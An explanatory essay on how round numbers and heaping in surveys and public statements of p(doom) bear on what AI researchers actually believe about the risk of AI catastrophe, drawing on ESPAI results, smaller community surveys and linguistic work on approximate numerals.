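# Round numbers in stated probabilities of AI catastrophe

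## Stated probabilities, rounding and heaping

Since 2016, survey teams have asked researchers how likely it is that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a similarly large catastrophe, and some researchers and executives now give their own figures in interviews and posts. Most of these figures are round. Suppose one researcher answers 5 percent and another answers 10 percent. How much larger the second researcher believes the risk to be depends on how coarsely they both round. If both round to the nearest whole percent, the second believes the risk is between 1.7 and 2.3 times as large as the first does. If both round to the nearest multiple of 5 percent, their beliefs may be almost the same, one just under 7.5 percent and the other just over it, or may differ by a factor of nearly five.

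### What p(doom) refers to

A stated probability of AI catastrophe is subjective. It measures how confident a person is that the catastrophe will happen, from 0 percent (impossible) to 100 percent (certain), not how often such events have happened before. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent considers the catastrophe as likely as drawing a red ball at random from an urn of 10 red balls and 90 white ones. A weather forecaster can check whether it rained on about one in ten of the days given a 10 percent chance of rain. There is no such record for human extinction, so nobody can use one to correct a habit of saying 10 percent when 6 percent would be more accurate.

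P(doom) is the usual shorthand for a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Speakers attach different time frames and conditions to it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI systems with human values at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) list two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50 percent with no time frame, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 percent within three years, assuming neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown.

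These three figures estimate different quantities. A person can hold 10 percent for the next decade and 50 percent for all time without contradiction, and a condition such as "no regulation" excludes every future in which governments step in. Hubinger's figure is also a lower bound, so it is consistent with a belief of either 12 or 30 percent.

Surveys at least use fixed wording. The main one for AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, sends to people who have published at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal. AI Impacts ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and published the latest results only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Each respondent is randomly given one of several versions of the risk question and types in a number, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before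 and After a Public Event* (2026) calls a free-form numerical response.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the question wordings used in the 2023 survey. In the general version, 1,321 people gave the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another 661 answered a version that specified human inability to control advanced AI systems as the cause, and 655 answered the general version with a time limit of 100 years. Respondents were assigned a version at random, so the groups should hold similar beliefs, and a large gap between their answers would suggest that the wording affected them.

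Nearly all respondents also answered a separate question about the long-run effect of machines that outperform people at every task. They had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". It is easier to make five numbers add up to 100 using multiples of five or ten, which is a reason to count round figures in these answers separately from the others.

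### From belief to stated number

A respondent's stated number is the one they type, and their latent belief is the probability or range of probabilities they held before rounding. A researcher with a latent belief of 6.2 percent might type 6, 5 or even 10. Another who believes only that the probability is "somewhere between 2 and 15 percent" might also type 5 or 10, and the survey data would not show the difference.

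*Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010) defines rounding as reporting one value whenever the real number lies in an interval. The width of this rounding interval depends on the person's granularity, which is the size of the steps they use when stating probabilities. An answer of 10 percent stands for 9.5 to 10.5 if the person uses steps of 1, 7.5 to 12.5 if they use steps of 5, and 5 to 15 if they use steps of 10.

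The steps need not be equal. A person who considers only 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent, and picks whichever is nearest to their belief, would say 5 for beliefs from 3 to 7.5 percent, 10 for 7.5 to 15, and 20 for 15 to 35. These intervals widen as the numbers grow, and each extends further above the stated number than below it.

Several answers from one person can show how coarsely that person rounds, which a single answer cannot. Someone who answers 3, 17 and 42 to three questions is plainly not rounding to tens, while someone who answers 10, 50 and 80 probably is. The 2010 paper proposes inferring each person's rounding in this way, then treating each answer as an interval rather than a point. Its data, from a long-running survey of older Americans called the Health and Retirement Study, show strong evidence of rounding, with large differences between respondents in how much they round. The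 method can also be applied to AI risk, since it needs only several probabilities per person and ESPAI collects those. But how older Americans round the chances of events in their own lives is weak evidence of how machine-learning researchers round the chance of extinction.

The degree of rounding can also vary along the scale. In the same American data, *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* reports that about half of the respondents gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle, while about 5 percent did the reverse. Someone in the first group might distinguish 2 percent from 3 percent but not 42 from 43. Many p(doom) figures lie near the low end, so they may also be rounded more finely than figures in the middle. But extinction is less familiar than one's own health or savings, and people may not give such fine answers about it.

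Rounding matters more when the steps are large compared with the probability being stated. The economist Gouret, writing about economic expectations, regards rounding to the nearest 1, 5 or perhaps 10 percent as relatively innocuous. He is more concerned about grosser rounding, where a person gives one number although only a wide interval would express the belief. For instance, someone who uses only 0, 50 and 100 says 50 for anything from 25 to 75. But for p(doom), even rounding to the nearest 10 is too coarse, because it turns a belief of 4 percent into 0 and a belief of 6 percent into 10, and the argument about AI risk is over beliefs of about that size.

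Rounding to the nearest step never moves a belief by more than half a step. Grace makes a similar argument in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, in response to the suspicion that people who type 5 percent really mean some minute chance. She argues that a person who believes 0.0001 percent and feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally type 0 or 1, and that it is hard to see why they would type 5. This is sound as an argument about rounding, but it doesn't rule out that some respondents choose their number in some other way.

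A rounding interval is also different from a person's uncertainty. A forecaster may report in steps of 1 percentage point and still regard anything from 3 to 30 percent as reasonable. Researchers have to ask for that wider range, but ESPAI's respondents give only a single figure. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put ESPAI's general question to 241 language models and asked for a best estimate with lower and upper bounds.

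### What a round number might signal

A round probability can be interpreted in three ways. The person may have only a vague sense of the risk and choose a number that sounds about right. They may be using the number to send a message, as when someone says 10 percent mainly to tell listeners that the risk is not negligible. Or they may have considered the question carefully and left out digits that the evidence cannot support.

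The choice between these views affects the rounding interval for a stated 10 percent. An interval of 5 to 15 percent may be about right if the speaker considered the number carefully, but far too narrow if the speaker meant it vaguely. If the speaker chose 10 percent to send a message, there may be no rounding interval, because the number did not come from rounding a belief.

### Median, quartiles and mean

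Survey reports usually give a few summary figures rather than every answer. For example, suppose seven people answer 0, 1, 5, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent.

The median is the middle answer of the sorted list, here the fourth, so 5 percent. The quartiles, a quarter and three quarters of the way up the list, are the second answer, 1 percent, and the sixth, 20 percent. Statistical programs use slightly different rules for quartiles on short lists. The distance between the quartiles, 19 percentage points, is the interquartile range, or IQR, which measures the spread of the middle half of the answers. The mean is the sum divided by the number of answers, 91 divided by 7, or 13 percent.

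If the most worried person says 99 instead of 50, the mean rises to 20 percent, while the median and both quartiles stay the same. A few very high answers can therefore pull the mean of a p(doom) survey far above its median. In the 2024 round of ESPAI, the lower quartile was 1 percent, the median 10 percent and the upper quartile 25 percent, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* The mean was about 18 percent, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio. With an odd number of respondents, the median is one person's actual answer, so it is round whenever that answer is.

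### How to detect heaping

Heaping is the piling up of answers on a few values, with few answers between them. If 30 of 200 people say 10 percent, two say 9 and one says 11, the answers heap at 10. A value that many people choose because it is easy to think of or say is called a focal number. A familiar example is 50 percent, which people often call "fifty-fifty". The economists McMahon, Petersen and Rholes describe heaping at rounded or salient numbers as pervasive in surveys where people supply their own figures. ESPAI is such a survey, so heaping there would not be surprising, but its extent has to be measured.

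The simplest test for rounding is to count the answers that fall on round numbers. Of the 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100, 21 are multiples of 5 and 11 are multiples of 10. If respondents were equally likely to choose any of them, about 20 percent of answers would be multiples of 5 and about 10 percent would be multiples of 10. Suppose 75 percent of answers are multiples of 5. If a share *r* of respondents always choose a multiple of 5 and the rest are equally likely to choose any whole percentage, about a fifth of the rest will also choose a multiple of 5. Then *r* + 0.2(1 − *r*) = 0.75, which gives *r* ≈ 0.69. On those assumptions, roughly two in three respondents are rounding to multiples of 5 or something coarser.

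Nobody expects beliefs about AI risk to be spread evenly from 0 to 100, but the 20 percent benchmark for multiples of 5 can still be roughly right. If beliefs follow an exponential distribution (a smooth curve that is highest at zero and falls steadily) with a mean of 16 percent, and everyone reports to the nearest whole percent, about 20 percent of answers are multiples of 5 and about 10 percent are multiples of 10. The benchmark is too low when most beliefs are tiny. With a mean of 2 percent, the share on multiples of 5 rises to about 27 percent, and most of those answers are zeros because everyone below half a percent reports 0. An analyst can guard against this by counting the zeros separately.

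A second check, which does not depend on the overall shape of the curve, is to compare how common neighbouring answers are. Beliefs that vary smoothly from person to person can form a hump around 10 percent, but then 9 and 11 must be nearly as common as 10. Researchers who accept the same argument but weigh a premise slightly differently will end up at 9, 10, 11 or 12. Beliefs formed like that do not produce tall columns at 10 and 20 with almost nothing on either side of 10. However, people could believe exactly 10 percent because they read that figure somewhere and adopted it. The heap would then be present in the beliefs themselves and not only in the reporting, and no count of answers could distinguish the two cases.

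Counting multiples of 5 also misses heaping at 1 percent, an answer about as easy to give as any on the scale. The test counts those answers as fine-grained, so it may understate heaping on subjects where many people give very low probabilities.

Both checks need numbers that people chose themselves. At the Harvard University event behind *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience picked from ranges instead. The median answer before the event was in the 40 to 60 percent range, but it is not known how many people who picked that range had exactly 50 in mind.

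## How often AI-risk answers land on round numbers

AI Impacts has put the anonymised answers to the 2023 ESPAI online, so anyone can count how many people typed 5 or 10. The summaries by Grace and colleagues and in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) give medians, means and the share of people above certain thresholds, but not the share who answered exactly 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 25 or 50 percent. The summary figures still limit what some of these shares can be, in one case to a narrow range.

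### Medians and quartiles

Three ESPAI questions ask directly about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. These were the results in 2023, in percent:

| Question | Answers | Median | IQR | Quartiles that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5 | 19 | 1 and 20 |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10 | 29 | 1 and 30 |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5 | 19.9 | 0.1 and 20 |

The last column is an inference, because Grace and colleagues report only the distance between the quartiles. The lower quartile can't be higher than the median, so on the general question it lies between 0 and 5 percent. The upper quartile is 19 points higher, so it lies between 19 and 24 percent. If both are whole numbers, six pairs are possible, and only 1 and 20 has an upper quartile that is a multiple of 5. Choosing that pair because it is round is a little circular. On the loss-of-control question,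 6 and 35 would also fit.

The 100-year question provides better evidence. An IQR of 19.9 means at least one quartile is not a whole number. The quartiles are most likely 0.1 and 20, because people type 0.1 percent to express a very small chance, but hardly anyone would type 19.9.

In the 2022 survey, only 149 people answered the general question and 162 the loss-of-control question, yet the medians were again 5 and 10 percent and the IQRs again 19 and 29 percentage points. If answers varied smoothly from person to person, the IQR in a group of 149 would typically differ from its true value by 2 to 5 percentage points, depending on the shape of the distribution, so an exact match on both questions would be quite a coincidence. Heaping makes the match unsurprising, because a quartile that falls on a tall heap at 20 stays there unless enough answers change to move it to the next heap. The means,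 which depend on every answer, did change, from 15.7 to 16.2 percent on the general question and from 20.5 to 19.4 percent on loss of control.

For the 2024 survey no inference is necessary, since the quartiles quoted earlier, 1 and 25 percent, come directly from Hanania.

Other medians in ESPAI are just as round. In 2023, 2,704 people divided 100 percent among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The medians were 10, 25, 20, 15 and 5 percent, all multiples of 5, while none of the means (23, 29, 21, 18 and 9 percent) was. Respondents also gave the probability of a dramatic speed-up in technology, and of machines vastly better than humans, within 2 and within 30 years of the first machines that outperform people at every task. The twelve medians for these questions across the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys are all multiples of 10.

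A median will be round if the people near the middle of the list round their answers, even if others don't. So these figures are good evidence that rounding is common among machine-learning researchers, but they can't show whether 60 percent of people in a survey round or 95 percent do.

### The gap between 5 and 10 percent

The clearest sign that ESPAI answers cluster on round numbers comes from the five-outcome question in 2022. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports a median of 5 percent for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". A quarter of respondents gave 0, and 48 percent gave at least 10 percent.

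The median answer was 5 percent, so at least half of the respondents gave 5 percent or less. Another 48 percent gave 10 percent or more. So at most about 2 percent gave an answer in between, such as 6, 7, 8 or 9 percent.

Fewer respondents answered 6, 7, 8 or 9 percent than would be expected without heaping. In total, 27 percent of respondents gave an answer above 0 and below 10 percent. If their answers had been spread evenly over the whole numbers from 1 to 9, about 12 percent of all respondents would have chosen 6, 7, 8 or 9. Even on a steep curve, where 1 percent is nine times as common as 9 percent, about 5 percent would have chosen one of those four numbers. The actual share was less than half of that 5 percent.

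Requiring the five answers to add up to 100 probably widened the gap. A researcher who puts the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 7 percent has to divide the other 93 among four boxes. Typing 25, 30, 20, 20 and 5 is much easier. The survey also gave people little reason to be precise. AI Impacts estimated that its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) would take around 15 minutes, and asked respondents in the introduction to "just give us your current best guesses".

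The loss-of-control question asks for a single number, so its answers don't have to add up to a total. In the 2022 data, a reader counted 62 people out of 162 who gave 20 percent or more. The median was 10, so if the two middle answers were both 10, at least 82 people gave 10 or less. That leaves at most 18 people who answered between 10 and 20, including everyone who said 15. Smooth curves with the same median or the same mean would put about 24 to 35 people in that range. This is weaker evidence than the gap between 5 and 10, but it suggests that people skip numbers even when their answers don't have to add up.

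Some of the quarter of respondents who answered 0 may have rounded down from a chance such as 0.2 percent, but others may consider the outcome impossible or may have used up their 100 percent on the other four outcomes. Another 2023 question asked how much slower AI progress would have been with half the funding or half the computing power. Grace and colleagues found many more answers of 0 and 100 percent to that question than they expected, and suspected that people had misunderstood it. They don't report the same suspicion about the risk questions.

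The limits are much looser for 2023. On the five-outcome question, 57.8 percent of respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 5 percent and 38 percent gave it at least 10, so about 20 percent answered from 5 to just under 10. Since the median was 5, at least 8 percent of all respondents must have answered exactly 5, and at most about 20 percent could have. That range is compatible with a moderate heap or a very large one. About 28 percent answered from 10 to just under 25, and one in ten answered 25 or above.

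AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) charts the 2022 answers, ordering every respondent by the probability they gave to the worst outcome. Where many people gave the same answer, the chart shows a flat step whose width is their share of respondents. But AI Impacts warns that its software may have distorted the widths of the columns or dropped some of them, so the chart is a poor basis for measuring the steps. AI Impacts does report that the share of people who put extremely bad outcomes at 50 percent or more rose from 3 percent in 2016 to 9 percent in 2022.

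When Grace and colleagues cleaned the 2023 dataset, they replaced answers containing words or symbols with numbers where the meaning seemed clear. They changed "<20", for example, to 20, so a respondent who gave only an upper limit looks the same as one who gave 20 percent as a best estimate. Such entries are probably few, but the change adds to the clustering at round numbers, since people tend to state limits in round numbers too.

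### Individual answers in the 2021 survey

Round answers can be counted in a smaller survey, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021). In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI and several other organisations. Both were about the chance that the future turns out far less valuable than it could have been, one because of too little technical research on AI safety and the other because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. This outcome is broader than human extinction because it includes futures in which people survive but lose most of what they might have achieved.

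Forty-four people replied. One of them gave ranges, and the other 43 gave a single number for each question. Bensinger released all the answers in a spreadsheet, and 28 of the 43 pairs also appear in his post. Nineteen of these stand next to comments that he quotes, eight more are there because two or three people gave the same pair, and one is in a note on how he read the entries. The 28 pairs break down as follows:

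| Cause of the loss | Multiples of 10 | Other multiples of 5 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little safety research | 17 | 5 | 6 |
| AI systems not doing what deployers intended | 18 | 4 | 6 |

Of the 56 numbers, 44 are multiples of 5 (79 percent) and 35 are multiples of 10 (63 percent). Without rounding, the shares would be about 20 and 10 percent.

These 28 pairs are not a random selection from the 43. Two people are much more likely to give the same pair if both round, so including matching pairs raises the count of round numbers. Among the 19 pairs with comments, 26 of the 38 numbers (68 percent) are multiples of 5. Under the earlier assumptions, that implies that about six in ten respondents round. Most of the survey's answers are round in any case, because the share for all 43 respondents would be 51 percent even if the other 15 had given no multiples of 5.

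The neighbouring values are consistent with heaping. Eleven of the 56 numbers are exactly 10 percent, none is 9 or 11, and one is 12. Six are exactly 50 percent, none is 49 or 51, and one is 48.

The pairs of answers also suggest that some respondents tend to round and others don't. Among the 19 respondents with comments, 12 gave two multiples of 5, five gave none (26 and 66, for example, or 98 and 96), and only two gave one multiple of 5 and one other number (10 and 12 percent, and 73 and 70 percent). If everyone had been equally likely to round any given answer, about eight people would have given such a mix. The pattern resembles the large differences between people in the Health and Retirement Study, but 19 people is a very small group, and the two questions are so similar that someone might simply have repeated an answer.

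An answer that is not round can still be approximate. The respondent who gave 68 and 63 percent added that these were "to the nearest 3 %age points". Neither number is a multiple of 5, so it is fair to group them with the fine-grained answers, but they are not precise to the nearest percentage point.

Writing answers as decimals may have favoured multiples of 10 percent. Most respondents used decimals such as 0.2, and Bensinger converted a few entries, such as 80 and 70, that were evidently percentages. Every probability with one decimal place is a multiple of 10 percent, so an answer like 0.15 takes an extra digit. On a form that asks for percentages, 15 is no longer than 20. This might explain part of the large share of tens, but not the lack of answers like 0.11 compared with 0.12 and 0.15, which are just as long.

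*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021), another survey of the same community, reports on 75 researchers who answered in August 2020. Respondents chose the probability closest to their own estimate from a list with five options below 1 percent, every whole number from 1 to 10, and only multiples of 5 after that. Nobody could answer 12 or 48 percent, so every answer above 10 percent had to be a round number, whatever the respondent's own estimate. The form does allow a fair test below 10 percent, since 6, 7, 8 and 9 were as easy to select as 5.

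### Public figures

Named people's estimates are harder to count because many are not single numbers. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* collects estimates from interviews, surveys, social media posts and public statements, and shows a range wherever the person gave one.

Ranges need to be counted separately from single estimates. If someone says "10 to 20 percent", counting both ends as round numbers would give that person twice the weight of someone who says 15, and counting the midpoint would record 15 percent, which the person never said. The respondent in Bensinger's survey who gave ranges answered 10 to 50 percent for one cause and 10 to 90 percent for the other. All the end points are multiples of 10, and the midpoints, 30 and 50, would look like two ordinary round estimates.

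Lower limits and verbal answers cause similar problems. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, opens with the views of two well-known researchers. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun believes it is effectively zero. "Effectively zero" could mean 0.01 percent or one in a billion, so recording it as 0 would add a multiple of 10 that LeCun may never have stated. Yampolskiy's 99 is not a multiple of 5, but it is hardly fine-grained, since it is the obvious choice for someone who is almost certain, just as 1 percent is for someone who considers the risk very small.

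Together with the three employees and former employees of AI companies quoted earlier, that makes five people:

| Person | Stated figure | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | more than 10 percent | lower limit at a multiple of 10 |
| Geoffrey Irving | about 50 percent | multiple of 10 |
| Marcus Williams | 70 percent | multiple of 10 |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99 percent | single number, not a multiple of 5 |
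| Yann LeCun | effectively zero | no number |

Only three of the five estimates are single numbers, and two of those are multiples of 10. Three numbers are far too few to show how often public figures round. All five estimates are also secondhand, so a journalist or researcher who wrote "about 50 percent" may have done some of the rounding. A proper count would use each person's own words, record the date, and include only the latest estimate from anyone who has changed their mind.

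A longer list would reduce the effect of any one entry, but it still wouldn't be a representative sample. People get onto such lists because they gave a number in public and someone thought it worth repeating. Yampolskiy and LeCun appear in the 2025 survey because their views are so far apart. A researcher who has never given a figure, or who once said "maybe 7 percent" in a talk that nobody reported, is left out. If short, memorable numbers are more likely to be repeated, round figures will be overrepresented on the list, and adding more names chosen the same way won't correct that.

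## The view that a round number shows vague belief

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave one of the best-known round figures, a chance of about 1 in 10 that "unaligned artificial intelligence" causes an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. He counts permanent collapse and dystopia as existential catastrophes, as well as extinction. In the caption to his table of estimates, he wrote that they represent "the right order of magnitude" and that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", as quoted in the online commentary *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*.

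With a factor of 3 either way, 10 percent covers 3.3 to 30 percent, a much wider range than the 5 to 15 percent that rounding to the nearest ten would give. Similarly, 5 percent covers 1.7 to 15 percent, and 20 percent covers 6.7 to 60 percent. A belief of 8 percent lies in all three ranges, so someone who says 5 and someone who says 20 may not disagree. Ord wrote that a sceptic who puts the risk at 1 in 100 is not so far from his position, because it would not take much evidence to move a person from one figure to the other. If most people hold beliefs like this, they say 10 percent because they have no more precise belief to report.

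One reader of the commentary suggested that the factor of 3 comes from rounding to the nearest power of ten. On a logarithmic scale, the halfway point between adjacent powers of ten is a factor of √10, or about 3.2, from each. If Ord rounded this way, his 1 in 10 would stand for anything from 3.2 to 32 percent. Several of his other estimates are also powers of ten, such as 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in a million for an asteroid strike. But he also gave about 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks from human activity and about 1 in 50 for a mixed group that includes nanotechnology. These differ by less than a factor of 2, so Ord evidently thought some finer distinctions worth making.

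He wrote only that the estimates could "easily" be off by a factor of 3, so his range isn't an outer limit either. The commentator found that factor surprisingly narrow for this subject, and pointed out that a high estimate of risk can be too high by a much larger factor than it can be too low. If the estimate is 10 percent, the true figure can be at most ten times higher but could be thousands of times lower.

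Some of the vagueness may also come from how the event is defined. The commentary's author could not tell whether Ord's estimate includes AI systems that faithfully serve a malicious operator, or systems that start a war by destabilising nuclear deterrence. A person might have a fairly definite belief about each of these and still round the total because it is unclear which to include.

### How listeners interpret round numerals

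Manfred Krifka, in *Approximate Interpretations of Number Words*, argues that people take round numbers loosely and other numbers exactly because they consider what else the speaker could have said. His example is a road sign near Zurich airport giving the distance to a stop sign as 103 metres. Visitors find it absurdly precise, but nobody would remark on a sign that said 100 metres.

Suppose a speaker reports a whole number between 1 and 100, and the listener doesn't know whether the speaker means it exactly or only to within about a tenth. If the speaker says "thirty-eight", the listener concludes that the number is exactly 38, because a speaker who was approximating could have used the shorter word "forty". If the speaker says "forty", both interpretations remain possible, because no shorter word covers the same range. But the approximate one covers roughly 36 to 44, which Krifka gives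 a prior chance of 8 percent, compared with 1 percent for exactly 40, so the listener does better to assume that the speaker is approximating.

Length can't fully explain why a round p(doom) would seem vague, because "nine" is as short as "ten" and 9 takes fewer keystrokes than 10. Krifka has another version of the argument for such cases, based on coarse and fine scales. Suppose a listener thinks a speaker is equally likely to use steps of 1, 5 or 10 points, and then hears "10 percent." On these scales, 10 stands for an interval 1, 5 or 10 points wide. If all the speaker's possible beliefs were equally likely beforehand, the three scales now have probabilities of 1/16, 5/16 and 10/16. The listener should be about 63 percent confident that the speaker uses steps of 10, and only 6 percent confident that the speaker means 10 to the nearest point. A listener who hears "nine percent" can tell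 that the speaker uses steps of 1, since 9 appears only on the finest scale.

Linguists disagree about how generally round numbers are read as approximate. Cummins (2019) observes that "100 people attended" can be true when 98 or 102 came, but his title, *Some contexts requiring precise number meanings*, points to exceptions. Katzir and Ariel take the opposite position to Krifka's in *Don’t overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp*.

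Even if listeners take "10 percent" loosely, the speaker's belief need not be vague. People often round the time of day even when they know it to the minute. In an earlier paper, Krifka also noted that the first speaker in a conversation sets its level of precision. If someone says that Vienna is 1,000 kilometres from Amsterdam, it is pedantic to correct them by a few kilometres. A researcher whose estimate is 12 percent might likewise say 10 because everyone else in the discussion is using multiples of ten.

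The linguistic case for vague belief is stronger when the speaker lacks exact information. Égré, Spector and colleagues (2021) analyse this situation in *On the Optimality of Vagueness*. They imagine a guest who is asked how many people were at a party. The guest is certain that there were between 40 and 100, thinks 70 the most likely number, and is 80 percent confident that there were between 60 and 80. "Between 40 and 100" is certain to be true but gives little information, and "between 60 and 80" may be false. "Around 70" doesn't rule out 55 or 85, and from it the listener learns which numbers the guest considers most likely. People also leave out "around" and say "thirty students" to mean around thirty.

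A respondent who types 10 percent could be doing what the guest does. On this account, the answer has no sharp limits at 5 and 15. It suggests that the respondent finds figures near 10 more credible than figures such as 4 or 25.

The main objection to the vague-belief view is that a vague belief does not explain why someone answers 10 percent rather than 3 or 30. Someone whose belief covers everything from 3 to 30 percent could honestly give any number in that range. If 10 percent seems more plausible to them than the other values, their belief is more precise than the range suggests, and they are reporting that by answering 10. If no value seems more plausible than the rest, something other than the belief must have determined their answer.

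Which round number people choose may depend partly on their number system. Krifka counted number words on Norwegian and Danish web pages. Norwegians wrote their word for 50 about twice as often as their word for 40 and four times as often as their word for 60. Danes, whose word for 50 is a shortened form of "half-third-times-twenty", wrote it less often than their word for 40 or their word for 60. Danes and Norwegians presumably have similar reasons to mention 50 of something. The effect may be weaker in surveys, where people type digits, but it suggests that the choice among round numbers can depend on habits unrelated to the subject.

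### When 50 percent means "I don't know"

The evidence for vague belief is best for answers of 50 percent. Several surveys that asked people for the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, found a spike of answers at 50. *Fifty-fifty=50%?* (Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin, 1999) reports two studies in which the spike appeared when people could give any number and vanished when they chose from a scale with explicit options. Some respondents to the open question were apparently using "fifty-fifty" to mean that they had no idea. *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2000) likewise describes people who answer 50 as a verbal phrase, without intending the number.

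ESPAI's risk questions use the open format that produces the spike at 50. But machine-learning researchers work with probabilities, so they may be less inclined to use 50 to express a vague belief.

The finding could be used to correct survey results. A survey team could put the same question to two comparable groups, one with an open box and one with an explicit scale, and treat the extra 50s in the open-box group as "don't know" answers. The team could then redistribute those answers in proportion to the others, which gives the same mean as leaving them out. If 100 people give a mean p(doom) of 16 percent, and six of the ten 50s are extra, the mean without those six is 13.8 percent. The correction assumes that people who don't know would otherwise have answered like everyone else, which is hard to check.

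Kleinjans and van Soest (2010), in *Nonresponse and Focal Point Answers to Subjective Probability Questions*, estimate the number of such answers without a second response format. They used data on 14,584 people from the Health and Retirement Study, who answered the same questions up to seven times over 12 years. In their model, a person first decides whether to decline to answer, to say 50 as an expression of complete uncertainty, or to give a real probability. Those who give a real probability then round it to a multiple of 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50. These were the results for the last available year, in percent of respondents:

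| Event | Answered 50 | Said 50 from complete uncertainty (model estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Health limits work within 10 years | 31.8 | 22.1 |
| Working full-time past age 62 | 14.7 | 4.5 |
| Leaving a bequest of $10,000 or more | 6.7 | 0.05 |
| Receiving an inheritance within 10 years | 3.9 | 0.5 |

The model uses the number of answers at 0 and 100 to separate 50s that come from rounding from 50s that mean "I don't know". People who round to the nearest 50 turn beliefs below 25 into 0 and beliefs above 75 into 100, so if rounding produces many 50s, it should also produce many 0s and 100s. The health question had few answers at either end, and rounding alone could not explain its many 50s. On the two money questions, rounding explained almost all the 50s. How often 50 means "I don't know" therefore depends heavily on the question, and none of these questions is much like one about human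 extinction.

People who tended to skip questions also tended to answer 50 because they were completely uncertain. On the health question, college graduates were about 8 percentage points less likely to give 50 for this reason than otherwise similar people with only a high-school education. Kleinjans and van Soest also describe earlier work by Lillard and Willis, who used focal answers to build an index of how precisely people think about probabilities. People who scored higher on the index were more likely to own stocks.

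The same reasoning applies to a stated p(doom) of 50 percent. Even a person who rounds to the nearest 50 gives that answer only for a belief of at least 25 percent, so a 50 comes either from such a belief or from someone who has no idea. Averaging all the 50s with the other answers treats an answer from someone who has no idea as a forecast of even odds.

Some people who answer 50 probably do mean even odds. A researcher may think that catastrophe depends mainly on whether a certain safety problem is solved in time, and see no reason to favour either outcome. The people who answered 50 in Bensinger's survey work on AI risk and had presumably thought about the question before. On ESPAI's five-outcome question, someone with no idea would more naturally put 20 percent in each box than 50 in one, yet 9 percent of respondents in 2022 gave the extremely bad outcome 50 percent or more.

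### Whether the numbers have a basis

A person can hold a definite belief with little evidence or theory to support it. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that this is true of all estimates of AI extinction risk. An insurer can justify a probability with records of similar drivers. An astronomer can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining the frequency of small impacts with a physical model. Forecasters of AI extinction have no similar past events or accepted theory to use, so they rely on their own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

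People who hold this view point to the spread of answers in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. After participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, the middle half of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25 and 12 percent. Three quarters of the superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, put it at 1 percent or less.

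A good track record on other questions would not show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1 percent. Telling them apart by their scores would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Someone could therefore round tiny risks up to 1 percent for a lifetime without their scores revealing it.

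Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that experts turn vague fears into pseudo-precise numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. They would use the term only for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower.

The essay also partly explains why a vague belief would be reported as 10 percent. Common scoring rules reward forecasters whose belief spans a wide range for reporting its mean. If someone gives equal weight to 0.1, 1 and 30 percent, the mean is about 10 percent, although two of the three values are 1 percent or lower. But nobody scores the answers to ESPAI, and few respondents probably do this calculation in their heads.

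The argument doesn't fully explain why people round. The superforecasters' median in the XPT was 0.38 percent, which isn't round, yet by Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning it is no better grounded than 10 percent. Weak evidence is a good reason to round, but many forecasters with equally weak evidence don't.

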